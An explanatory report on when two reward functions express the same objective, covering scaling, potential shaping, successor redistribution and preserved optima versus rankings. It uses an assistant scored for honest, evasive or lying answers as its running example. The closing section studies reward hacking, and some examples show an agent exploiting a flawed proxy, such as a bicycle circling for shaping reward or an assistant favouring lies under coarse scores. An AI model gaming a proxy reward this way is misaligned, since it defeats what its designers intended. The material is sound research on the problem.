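# When two reward functions count as the same objective

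## Reward functions, policies and the meaning of "the same"

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so the reward function defines its goal. A chess program, for example, gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and has to work out for itself how to play. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number over time.

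If a goal is a reward function, though, many different functions seem to express the same goal. Changing the chess program's rewards to 2 for a win and −2 for a loss does not change the best way to play, so it seems odd to say that the program now has a different objective. People who write rewards by hand often rewrite them and want to know what they have changed. The question matters even more to people who infer rewards from data, such as demonstrations by an expert. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that several reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. This is called partial identifiability, and whether it is a problem depends on whether the functions that fit the data differ in a way that matters.

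### An assistant with three answers

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent making a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities τ, an initial distribution μ₀ over states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, receives a reward and moves to a next state s' with probability τ(s'|s,a).

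"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so the state has to include anything about the past, such as an earlier action, that still affects the future.

Suppose an assistant faces the same situation at every step. It receives a reward of 1 for answering honestly, 0.4 for answering evasively, and 0 for lying. The discount factor is 0.9. This is an MDP with one state and three actions, all of which lead back to that state.

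A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always answer honestly" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin between honesty and lying. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … along it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts now. At 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an infinite sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value.

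A constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), so an assistant that is always honest earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One that always evades earns 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, and one that always lies earns 0. Policies that involve chance are compared by expected return, J(π) = E[G], which averages the return over the trajectories the policy could produce. The coin-tosser averages 0.5 a step, so its expected return is 5. An assistant that lies half the time therefore does better under this reward than one that always evades, which whoever chose the value 0.4 may not have intended.

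### Values, advantages and the best policy

Three more quantities come up constantly in work on comparing rewards. The value function is the expected return from a given state onwards, for an agent that follows π:

V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s]

The action-value function, or Q-function, is the expected return of taking action a once and following π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')]

Here S' is the next state, which is random. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average:

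A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

For the assistant that always evades, V is 4. If it gives one honest answer and then goes back to evading, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so honesty has an advantage of 0.6. If it lies once instead, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, an advantage of −0.4.

An optimal policy is one that maximises expected return:

π* ∈ argmax J(π)

A finite MDP always has at least one and may have many, but they all share the same value function V* and the same Q-function Q*. For the assistant the optimal policy is to be honest every time, which gives V* = 10 and these figures for each answer:

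| Answer | Score | Return if given at every step | Q* (given once, honest afterwards) | Advantage under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Evasive | 0.4 | 4 | 9.4 | −0.6 |
| Lie | 0 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

One evasion reduces the reward by 0.6, and evading at every step reduces the return by 6. The assistant's answers don't affect the situation it faces next, so it could pick the highest-scoring answer at each step and ignore the future. The discount factor therefore changes the size of the returns here but not which answer is best. In most MDPs, actions affect later states, so the best action can depend on the discount factor.

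Papers differ in how they define an "optimal" policy. Skalse and colleagues call a policy optimal if it maximises J. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition that requires the policy to take only optimal actions in every state. A policy can maximise J without meeting this requirement, because it may take suboptimal actions in states that it never reaches. The two definitions agree when there is only one state.

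### What a reward can depend on

Reward functions come in three common forms. R(s) depends only on the state, R(s,a) depends on the state and the action the agent takes there, and R(s,a,s') depends on the next state as well. In this report, an action-scored reward is one of the form R(s,a), and a state-scored reward is one that depends only on the state the agent is in or arrives at.

The assistant's reward is action-scored. It has to be because the MDP has only one state, so a reward of the form R(s) would give the same value at every step, whether the assistant was honest, evasive or lying.

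The more general forms contain the simpler ones: R(s) is just a reward R(s,a) that takes no notice of a. Going the other way takes some work, and there are two methods. The first is to average. Given a reward R₁(s,a,s'), define

R₂(s,a) = E[R₁(s,a,S')]

where the average runs over the next states that action a can lead to. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy then has the same expected return as before, so it looks as though the dependence on s' added nothing. But they also warn that the two rewards are equivalent only relative to one particular set of transition probabilities. Suppose a courier earns 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for a late one, and that the fast road gets it there on time with probability 0.8. Averaging gives "take the fast road" a score of 0.8. Then it snows, and the probability drops to 0.3. The original reward still pays for parcels on time. The averaged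 one goes on paying 0.8 for taking the road.

The second method is to add states. Skalse and colleagues note that an MDP whose reward uses s, a and s' has an "equivalent" MDP (the scare quotes are theirs) with a simpler form of reward and some auxiliary states, so they say the choice of form is "usually a formality" when modelling a task. They make an exception for learning a reward from data, because the learner may have no data about the auxiliary states. Choosing the simpler form then means assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the true reward ignores the next state, and possibly the action too.

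### Sorting rewards into classes

Mathematicians use equivalence relations to describe things that are "the same in some respect". Under such a relation, everything is equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x, and if y is also equivalent to z, then x is equivalent to z. "Has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation on people. The people who share a given birthday form an equivalence class, and each person belongs to exactly one class.

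"Is roughly equal to" is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. If two scores are roughly equal when they differ by at most 0.1, then 0.40 is roughly equal to 0.48, and 0.48 to 0.56, but 0.40 is not roughly equal to 0.56. Saying that two rewards are nearly the same objective therefore requires a measure of distance, because equivalence classes can't express near-sameness.

Skalse and colleagues define exact sameness using anything, f(R), that can be computed from a reward function R. Two rewards are equivalent when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and every choice of f gives an equivalence relation. If f(R) is the set of best answers for the assistant, the assistant's possible reward functions fall into seven classes, one for each non-empty selection from the three answers (ties are allowed). The scores 1, 0.4 and 0 belong to the class in which honesty alone is best, and so do 100, −3 and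 99. If f(R) is the reward function itself, every reward is alone in its class, and if f(R) is the same for every R, there is only one class.

Both what a learner can find out and what a user needs to know can be described as functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would give rise to, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Any remaining ambiguity about the reward is then harmless for this use, though it may matter for another use with a different g.

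### The same for what purpose?

Whether two rewards are the same objective therefore depends on what the reward is for. Suppose a second reward gives 1 for an honest answer, 0.9 for a lie and 0 for an evasion. Being honest every time is the best policy under both this reward and the assistant's, but the two rank lying and evading in opposite orders. Always lying returns 0 under the assistant's reward and 9 under the second, while always evading returns 4 under the assistant's and 0 under the second.

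If training reliably finds the optimal policy, these differences between the rewards will never show. But Skalse and colleagues observe that people often use algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find it, and suggest it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which ones are optimal. An assistant that trained on the second reward and settled into lying would get nine tenths of the maximum return under that reward, but zero under the first.

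The purpose may also have little to do with training. Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward from someone's behaviour, which are to imitate the behaviour and to understand what the person wants. For imitation, it matters little whether the inferred reward matches the person's real intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation, but matching them is the goal when the aim is to understand the person.

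When people call two rewards the same, then, they may have any of these in mind:

- One reward turns into the other by a standard rewriting, such as a change of scale, an added constant or potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of states.
- The two have the same optimum: the same set of optimal policies in a given environment.
- They have the same ranking: they order all policies identically by expected return in that environment.
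- No amount of a given kind of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, could tell them apart.
- The distance between them is small, so that choosing a policy by one reward loses little return by the other's measure (the name for that loss is regret).
- They still agree after the environment changes.
- A learning algorithm with limited time ends up with the same behaviour from either.
- They value the same things for the same reasons, which is a stronger claim than recommending the same choices.

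One kind of rewriting is a hard case for all of these criteria. Suppose the assistant's state is augmented with a record of the previous state and action. The reward can then depend on the state instead of the action: 1 if the record shows an honest answer, 0.4 if it shows an evasive one and 0 if it shows a lie. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use the reward to express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and the two versions seem to fall on different sides of that line, even though the change looks like a formality on paper. The original version rewards the assistant for answering honestly, while the new one rewards it for being in a state whose record shows an honest answer. Are these the same objective under each criterion, and do the two versions train and generalise alike?

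## Scaling, shifting and potential shaping

Economists had a version of this problem before reinforcement learning existed. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number, called utility. They assumed that the person can compare any two gambles and that the comparisons are transitive. They also assumed that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse a preference between them. They proved that a utility function then exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that the only changes that preserve its fit to the choices are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant.

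The assistant's three answers show why. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain evasion and a gamble with a 40% chance of an honest answer and a 60% chance of a lie. A utility function u fits this only if

u(evasive) = 0.4 u(honest) + 0.6 u(lie)

Choosing numbers for honesty and lying therefore settles the number for evasion. If they are 1 and 0, evasion gets 0.4. If they are 30 and 10, evasion gets 18, the result of multiplying 0.4 by 20 and adding 10. Squaring the original scores gives 1 for honesty, 0.16 for evasion and 0 for lying, which keeps the answers in the same order but changes the order of some gambles. A 30% chance of honesty and a 70% chance of a lie is worth 0.3 under both sets of scores, which is worse than evasion under the original scores and better under the squared ones.

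According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances. This suits an MDP, where the transition probabilities are part of the model. If we treat the return as utility, multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every expected return by c, so the order of policies stays the same in any environment. Adding a constant to the return also preserves the order. But designers usually add a constant to the reward at each step, which does not always change every return by the same amount.

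### A constant at every step

If the process never ends, adding k to every reward adds k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ) to every return. With k = 1, the assistant's returns rise from 10, 4 and 0 to 20, 14 and 10. Every policy gains 10, so the differences between their returns stay the same.

If the agent can end the episode, the gain depends on how long it keeps going. An episode of N steps gains

k(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

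which is larger for larger N when k is positive. Suppose a robot gets −1 at every step until it leaves a building, and nothing afterwards. The door is three steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer who dislikes negative numbers adds 2 to the reward for each step.

| Reward per step | Return for leaving in three steps | Return for never leaving |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.71 | −10 |
| +1, after adding 2 | 2.71 | 10 |

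The robot should leave at once under the original reward and stay forever under the new one. Subtracting a constant can do the reverse. A robot that earns 1 for each step it stays at work will head for the exit if the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for each step.

### Potential shaping

A larger family of safe changes came out of attempts to help agents learn. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of shaping that goes wrong. A bicycle loses 1 for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever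 than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The designer can fix this by subtracting the 3 when the bicycle moves back. Klassen gives the positions along the road potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A round trip then earns a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the extra rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general rule that, in the undiscounted case, the extra rewards around any loop must sum to zero.

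With discounting, the extra reward is

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential, a function that assigns a number to each state. The designer can choose any numbers, because almost all of them cancel. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the sum telescopes. If the process never ends and γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and every trajectory's return falls by Φ(s₀).

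Now take the average over all trajectories that start in state s with action a. For every policy π,

Q'^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q' is the Q-function under the shaped reward. The value function falls by Φ(s) too, so the advantage of each action, Q − V, doesn't change. And since J falls by the average potential of the initial state, which no policy can influence, shaping preserves the order of all policies and not only the best ones. This fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's result: from any given starting state, shaping only adds a constant to the return.

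Klassen proves the result for optimal policies in another way, using the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of what follows:

Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γ max Q*(S',a')]

The maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(S') inside the expectation:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(S',a') − Φ(S'))]

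This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ as the Q-function. The equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function for the shaped reward. Subtracting Φ(s) changes every action's value in state s by the same amount, so the best action is unchanged.

The assistant has only one state, so its potential is a single number. If the potential equals the state's optimal value, 10, the shaping term is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the scores 1, 0.4 and 0 become 0, −0.6 and −1. These new scores are the advantages under the optimal policy, and the shaped optimal value is 0. The same holds in any MDP when Φ = V*. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea back to Porteus, who proved a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

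Adding a constant k at every step is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. It is harmless when the term γ^T Φ(s_T) vanishes, but not for the robot, where that term remains.

### Terminal states need potential zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when an episode stops after N steps. The shaped return is

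G' = G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), but it can affect where and when the episode ends, so the middle term can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, each one step from the starting state. Entering the first yields a reward of 0 and entering the second yields 100, so the agent should choose the second. Suppose the first has a potential of 1,000, the second 10 and the starting state 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first and 100 + 9 = 109 for the second, so the agent chooses the wrong one. It makes the same mistake for any γ above 10/99.

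He fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. The two shaped rewards are then 0 and 100, as they should be. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final transition, but that doesn't work because the leftover term becomes γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)), which depends on the second-to-last state.

The rule also fixes the robot's reward. Adding 2 per step corresponds to a potential of −20, and the terminal state has potential zero, so the bonus for the last move must be 0 − (−20) = 20 instead of 2. Leaving through the door in three steps now returns −2.71 + 20 = 17.29 and never leaving returns −10 + 20 = 10, so leaving is again the better choice.

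Many programs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Grześ points out that the final state of such an episode counts as terminal, so its potential must be zero for that episode, though it can keep its usual value in others. A non-zero terminal potential does no harm in one situation, which Klassen's bicycle example illustrates. The example has no discounting and a single goal with a potential of 9, so every policy that is certain to reach the goal gains the same 9.

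The leftover term can survive without any terminal state if the potential has no upper limit. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) warn about this in *Calculus on MDPs*, and their setting of an endless line can be used to construct an example. An agent at position 0 chooses left or right and walks in that direction for ever, with γ = 0.9. Give position n on the right a potential of (10/9)^n, and give 0 and every position on the left a potential of zero. The first step right earns 0.9 × 10/9 − 0 = 1 in shaping reward, and every later step earns 0. Later rewards never cancel the 1 gained by going right, because the potential grows as fast as the discount factor shrinks it.

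### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Potential shaping owes its standing to a 1999 theorem with two directions. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based term preserves the optimal policies, and that any other addition "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP. People often shorten this to "only potential shaping preserves the optimal policy", which is wrong. The two directions are:

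- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential shaping, then for every set of transition probabilities and every base reward R, R + F has the same optimal policies as R.
- **Necessity.** If F is not potential shaping, then there is some set of transition probabilities and some base reward R for which adding F changes the optimal policies.

So necessity applies when a designer must choose a safe F without knowing the environment or the reward it will be added to. For example, suppose F gives 1 more for action a than for action b in some state, even when both lead to the same next state. No potential could do this, since γΦ(s') − Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action. If the transition probabilities are such that a and b always lead to the same next state, and the base reward R favours b by 0.5, then the best action is b under R and a under R + F.

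But that argument depends on being able to choose R. For a single fixed reward, more changes are safe, even if the environment is completely unknown. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and every state offers two ordinary actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, and a disastrous one with a reward of −1,000. The best possible future after any action is worth at most 10 from the next step on, or 9 now. The disastrous action is therefore worth at most −1,000 + 9 = −991, while an ordinary action is worth at least 0 if the agent keeps choosing ordinary ones. No optimal policy takes the disastrous action in a state it can reach, whatever the transition probabilities.

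Lowering the disastrous action's reward from -1,000 to -1,001 in one state leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, because the action is still never worth taking. Yet the change is not potential shaping, because it lowers the reward for one action and leaves the others alone. Nor is it a combination of shaping and scaling. Shaping preserves the gap in reward between two actions that lead to the same next state, and scaling multiplies all such gaps by the same number. The gap between the two ordinary actions is still 1, so that number would have to be 1, but the gap between the disastrous action and the one that earns 0 has grown from 1,000 to 1,001.

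This doesn't contradict the theorem. The same F, which is −1 for that action in that state and 0 elsewhere, would change the best choice if added to a reward that favoured the action by only 0.5. It is safe here because this reward leaves a wide margin. Shaping is safe whatever the margin, so it can be used without measuring it. If the transition probabilities are known and fixed, other changes are also safe, including successor redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states without changing its expected value.

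### Potentials over actions and over time

Sometimes a designer wants to recommend an action and not just a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on both:

F(s,a,s',a') = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

The sum telescopes as before, but what remains at the start is now Φ(s,a), which depends on the agent's first action:

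Q'^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

Different actions in the same state lose different amounts of value, so the action with the highest Q' may not be the best one. To correct this, the agent adds the potential back and picks the action with the highest Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

Suppose a designer encourages honesty by giving honest answers a potential of 2 and other answers 0. For an assistant that is honest from the next step on, the original Q-values are 10 for honesty, 9.4 for evasion and 9 for lying. Shaping changes these to 8, 9.4 and 9, so advice meant to favour honesty makes evasion look best. Adding the potential back corrects this by restoring the original Q-values.

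The other extension is to potentials that change over time. Designers often generate the potential automatically while the agent learns, and some had thought that the potential must settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this isn't necessary. They define

F(s,t,s',t') = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. Every return then falls by Φ(s₀,t₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. They demonstrated the result with random potentials that never settled.

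In this version, when the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. Suppose a state's potential is 5 on arrival and rises to 8 before the agent leaves. The program has added 5, suitably discounted, so it must subtract 5. If it subtracts the current value, 8, the two terms don't cancel, and policies that pass through the state are penalized relative to policies that avoid it.

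Potentials that depend on both actions and time need both corrections. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning such a potential from an expert's advice, and argued that no correction was needed if the potential started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found a flaw in the proof. The amount missing from each action's value is its current potential, Φ_t(s,a), not its initial one. The problem was hard to notice when the advice was good, because good advice pointed towards the optimal policy anyway, but bad advice could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy.

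Potentials that change over time are now common. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of shaping methods that adapt during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) observes that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that is fixed, whereas in current systems both the learner and the information that guides it keep changing.

A potential that depends on the *previous* action is simpler. If the state includes that action, the potential is an ordinary function of the state, and the agent can choose actions using Q' without adding the potential back.

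### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to lift a weight up a hill, ignoring friction, depends on the heights of the start and the finish and not on the path between them. Physicists call a force with this property conservative, and it is always the gradient of some potential. Jenner and colleagues turned the resemblance into mathematics by treating an MDP as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows. They define a discounted gradient,

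(grad Φ)(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

which is exactly the shaping term. The return is the counterpart of a line integral, the total that a path collects. They call a reward conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return, and prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

Physicists also use a local test for whether a force is conservative. They compute its curl, which measures how much the force pushes things around in loops. The version for rewards uses "diamonds", which are pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. The curl of a reward on a diamond is the discounted reward along one route minus the discounted reward along the other.

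Suppose a courier can reach a customer by a bridge or a tunnel. The rewards are 1 and then 0 on the bridge route, and 0 and then 2 on the tunnel route. With γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 1 and 1.8, so the curl is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. If the bridge has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0, shaping adds 4.5 to the first reward on the bridge route and subtracts 5 from the second, which is 4.5 after discounting. These changes cancel, so the route is still worth 1 and the curl is still −0.8.

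Shaping never changes the curl. Conversely, two rewards with the same curl differ only by shaping if the graph is "diamond-complete", which means that any two transitions out of the same state can continue to a common state one step later. Without this condition, some differences between rewards may not affect the curl. For example, if a road forks and the branches never meet again, no diamond contains both branches, so adding 5 to the reward for taking the left one doesn't change the curl.

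Every pair of two-answer sequences is a diamond for the assistant, because there is only one state. Being honest twice is worth 1.9 and being evasive then honest is worth 1.3, so the curl is 0.6. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the curl at 0.6, but doubling them makes it 1.2. The curl identifies rewards up to shaping, so a comparison that also ignores scale has to adjust for it separately.

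The framework also strengthened the 1999 theorem. The original proof of necessity assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. A designer usually knows more than that, for example that a robot on a grid can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, even if the positions of the walls are still unknown. This knowledge rules out many of the environments that the original proof could use as counterexamples to a bad F, so some additions other than shaping might have become safe.

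Jenner and colleagues proved that if the graph has what they call distinguishing actions, bounded potential shaping is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies in every environment consistent with the graph and for every base reward. A graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever two different next states are possible from some state, there are two different actions that could lead to them, one to each. Other additions can still be safe for a particular base reward, as the change from 1,000 to 1,001 is.

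Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose a machine has a single button, which moves it to one of two states at random. Adding 5 to the reward whenever it lands in the first state is not potential shaping, since different trajectories from the same start gain different amounts. But it can't change the optimal policy, because pressing the button is the only available action.

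## Same best policies and same ranking of policies

Potential shaping is safe in every environment, but many more changes are safe in a single environment with known transition probabilities. How many depends on whether the two rewards must have only the *same optimum*, meaning the same optimal policies, or the *same ranking*, meaning the same order of all policies (J₁(π) > J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π')).

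Two rewards with the same ranking also have the same optimum, because the optimal policies are the ones at the top of the order. But two rewards can agree about the top and disagree about everything below it. Suppose someone swaps the assistant's scores for evasion and lying:

| Answer given at every step | Original score | Return | Swapped score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
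| Evasive | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |

Both sets of scores make constant honesty the only optimal policy, but they rank evading and lying in opposite orders.

The difference matters if honesty becomes unavailable, perhaps because the assistant has to keep a secret. The best remaining policy under the swapped scores is to lie every time. By the original scores, lying earns 0 a step and evasion earns 0.4, so the assistant loses 0.4 a step, or 4 in total. This couldn't have happened if the two rewards had the same ranking of policies, because removing some policies doesn't change the order of the rest.

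### Moving reward between next states

Successor redistribution changes how much reward each next state brings while keeping the average for every state and action the same:

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')]

On the fast road, the courier's parcels arrive on time with probability 0.8. A reward of 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for a late one averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for a parcel on time and 4 for a late one has the same average, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The courier's only choice is whether to take the road, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, even though the second rewards only lateness. This holds as long as the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

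Rewards on impossible transitions can take any value without changing which policies are best or how policies rank. If the fast road never leads to the wrong city, the agent never receives the reward for arriving there by that road, so that reward could be a million or minus a million.

Redistribution is also the only change that leaves the Q-function alone, as Skalse and colleagues proved. The reason is visible in the definition of Q, which rearranges to

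E[R(s,a,S')] = Q^π(s,a) − γE[V^π(S')]

A policy's Q-function determines its value function, and so everything on the right-hand side. This gives the average reward for each state and action, but not the reward for each next state. If the reward is action-scored, it doesn't depend on the next state, so it equals that average.

### Every reward with the same ranking

Scaling by a positive constant, potential shaping and successor redistribution all preserve the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given finite environment where the agent can reach every state, two rewards have the same ranking if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

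The assistant example has only one state, so redistribution does nothing and shaping adds a constant. The rewards that rank policies the same way as 1, 0.4 and 0 are therefore c + k, 0.4c + k and k, for any positive c and any k. The reward for evasion is always 40% of the way from the reward for lying to the reward for honesty. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result again, because a policy that picks its answers at random is a gamble over answers.

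The proof rests on discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy makes each transition, with later visits counting for less:

η^π(s,a,s') = Σ γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a, S_(t+1) = s')

The sum runs over all time steps t. Expected return is these counts multiplied by the rewards and added up:

J(π) = Σ η^π(s,a,s') R(s,a,s')

This time the sum runs over all transitions. The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, and J is linear in them.

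The assistant's counts for its three answers always add up to 10. They are (10, 0, 0) if it is always honest and (5, 0, 5) if it tosses a coin to choose between honesty and lying. The counts of all possible policies fill a triangle with corners at (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). A reward function gives each point of the triangle a height. Because J is linear, these heights form a flat, tilted surface with straight, parallel contour lines. Under the original scores, the contour through the evasive corner meets the opposite edge at (4, 0, 6), the policy that is honest 40% of the time and lies otherwise.

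If two rewards have the same ranking, they have the same contour lines, and uphill is the same way for both. Two flat surfaces like that can differ only in steepness and overall height, so

J₂ = aJ₁ + b

for some positive a and some b. To get from one reward to the other, first multiply R₁ by a. Then apply shaping with a potential of −b in every initial state, which raises every policy's return by b. The result gives every policy exactly the same return as R₂ does, though it may still be a different function.

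Counting dimensions shows that redistribution and shaping account for every change that leaves all returns the same. With two states and two actions, a reward function is a list of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The visit counts of all the policies span three dimensions, one for the free probability in each state and one more because the counts have a fixed nonzero total. That leaves 8 − 3 = 5 dimensions of changes that don't affect any policy's return. Redistribution supplies four of them, one for each pair of state and action. Shaping supplies the fifth, since it has two potentials to choose but must keep their average over the initial states at zero. The two kinds of change don't overlap, so together they fill all five dimensions. The same count works for any number of states and actions.

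The theorem's condition doesn't depend on the initial distribution, so two rewards that rank policies identically from one starting distribution do so from any other. They therefore also have the same optimal policies under the stricter definition, which requires the best actions even in states the policy never reaches. The rankings still match if the agent starts in one of those states, so the same actions are best there under both rewards.

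### Every reward with the same optimum

Far more rewards share an optimum. Skalse and Abate describe them all with what they call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of states for which every state s and action a satisfy

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

To build R₂, we can first choose any values for Ψ, the new value function, which gives the amount an optimal agent will collect from each state onward. We then set the rewards so that each action that was optimal before yields exactly the amount chosen for its state, counting both its immediate reward and the discounted value of where it leads. Every other action must yield less, by any amount.

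If the value chosen for the assistant is −50, an honest answer must earn −5, because −5 + 0.9 × (−50) = −50. Evasion and lying can earn anything below −5, such as −6 and −1,000 in either order. The swapped scores come from choosing a value of 10. An honest answer then gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which matches the chosen value, while evasion gives 9 and lying gives 9.4.

The recipe works because it restates the Bellman equation for R₂. In each state, the left-hand side equals Ψ(s) for at least one action and exceeds it for none, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over actions. Only the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies that equation, so Ψ is that function, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones under R₂. By construction, they are also the optimal ones under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as Ψ.

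A standard form makes the two criteria easy to compare. *Reward balancing* is a family of methods that solve an MDP by changing its rewards until the best policy is obvious. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "normal form", obtained by shaping a reward with its own optimal value function. Its entries are the optimal advantages, which are 0, −0.6 and −1 for the original scores and 0, −1 and −0.6 for the swapped ones. Two rewards have the same best policies if their normal forms have zeros in the same places. They rank all policies the same way if one normal form is a positive multiple of the other.

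### Rewards that never disagree

Requiring the same ranking of policies may seem stricter than a designer needs. Suppose the designer can't tell evasions from lies, and scores the assistant 1 for honesty and 0 for anything else. Unlike the original scores, these don't separate evasions from lies, but they don't seem to put anything in the wrong order.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a simplification is safe. Reward hacking is what happens when an agent optimises an imperfect substitute for the true reward, called a proxy, and does badly by the true reward as a result. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π' with

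J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable pair can differ about ties, since one reward may rank two policies equally while the other separates them, but the two rewards never point in opposite directions.

The coarse scores fail this test. Compare constant evasion with a policy that is honest 20% of the time and lies otherwise:

| Policy | Return by the original scores | Return by the coarse scores |
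|---|---|---|
| Always evade | 4 | 0 |
| Honest 20%, lie 80% | 2 | 2 |

An assistant that switches from evading to mostly lying raises its return under the coarse scores but halves its return under the original ones.

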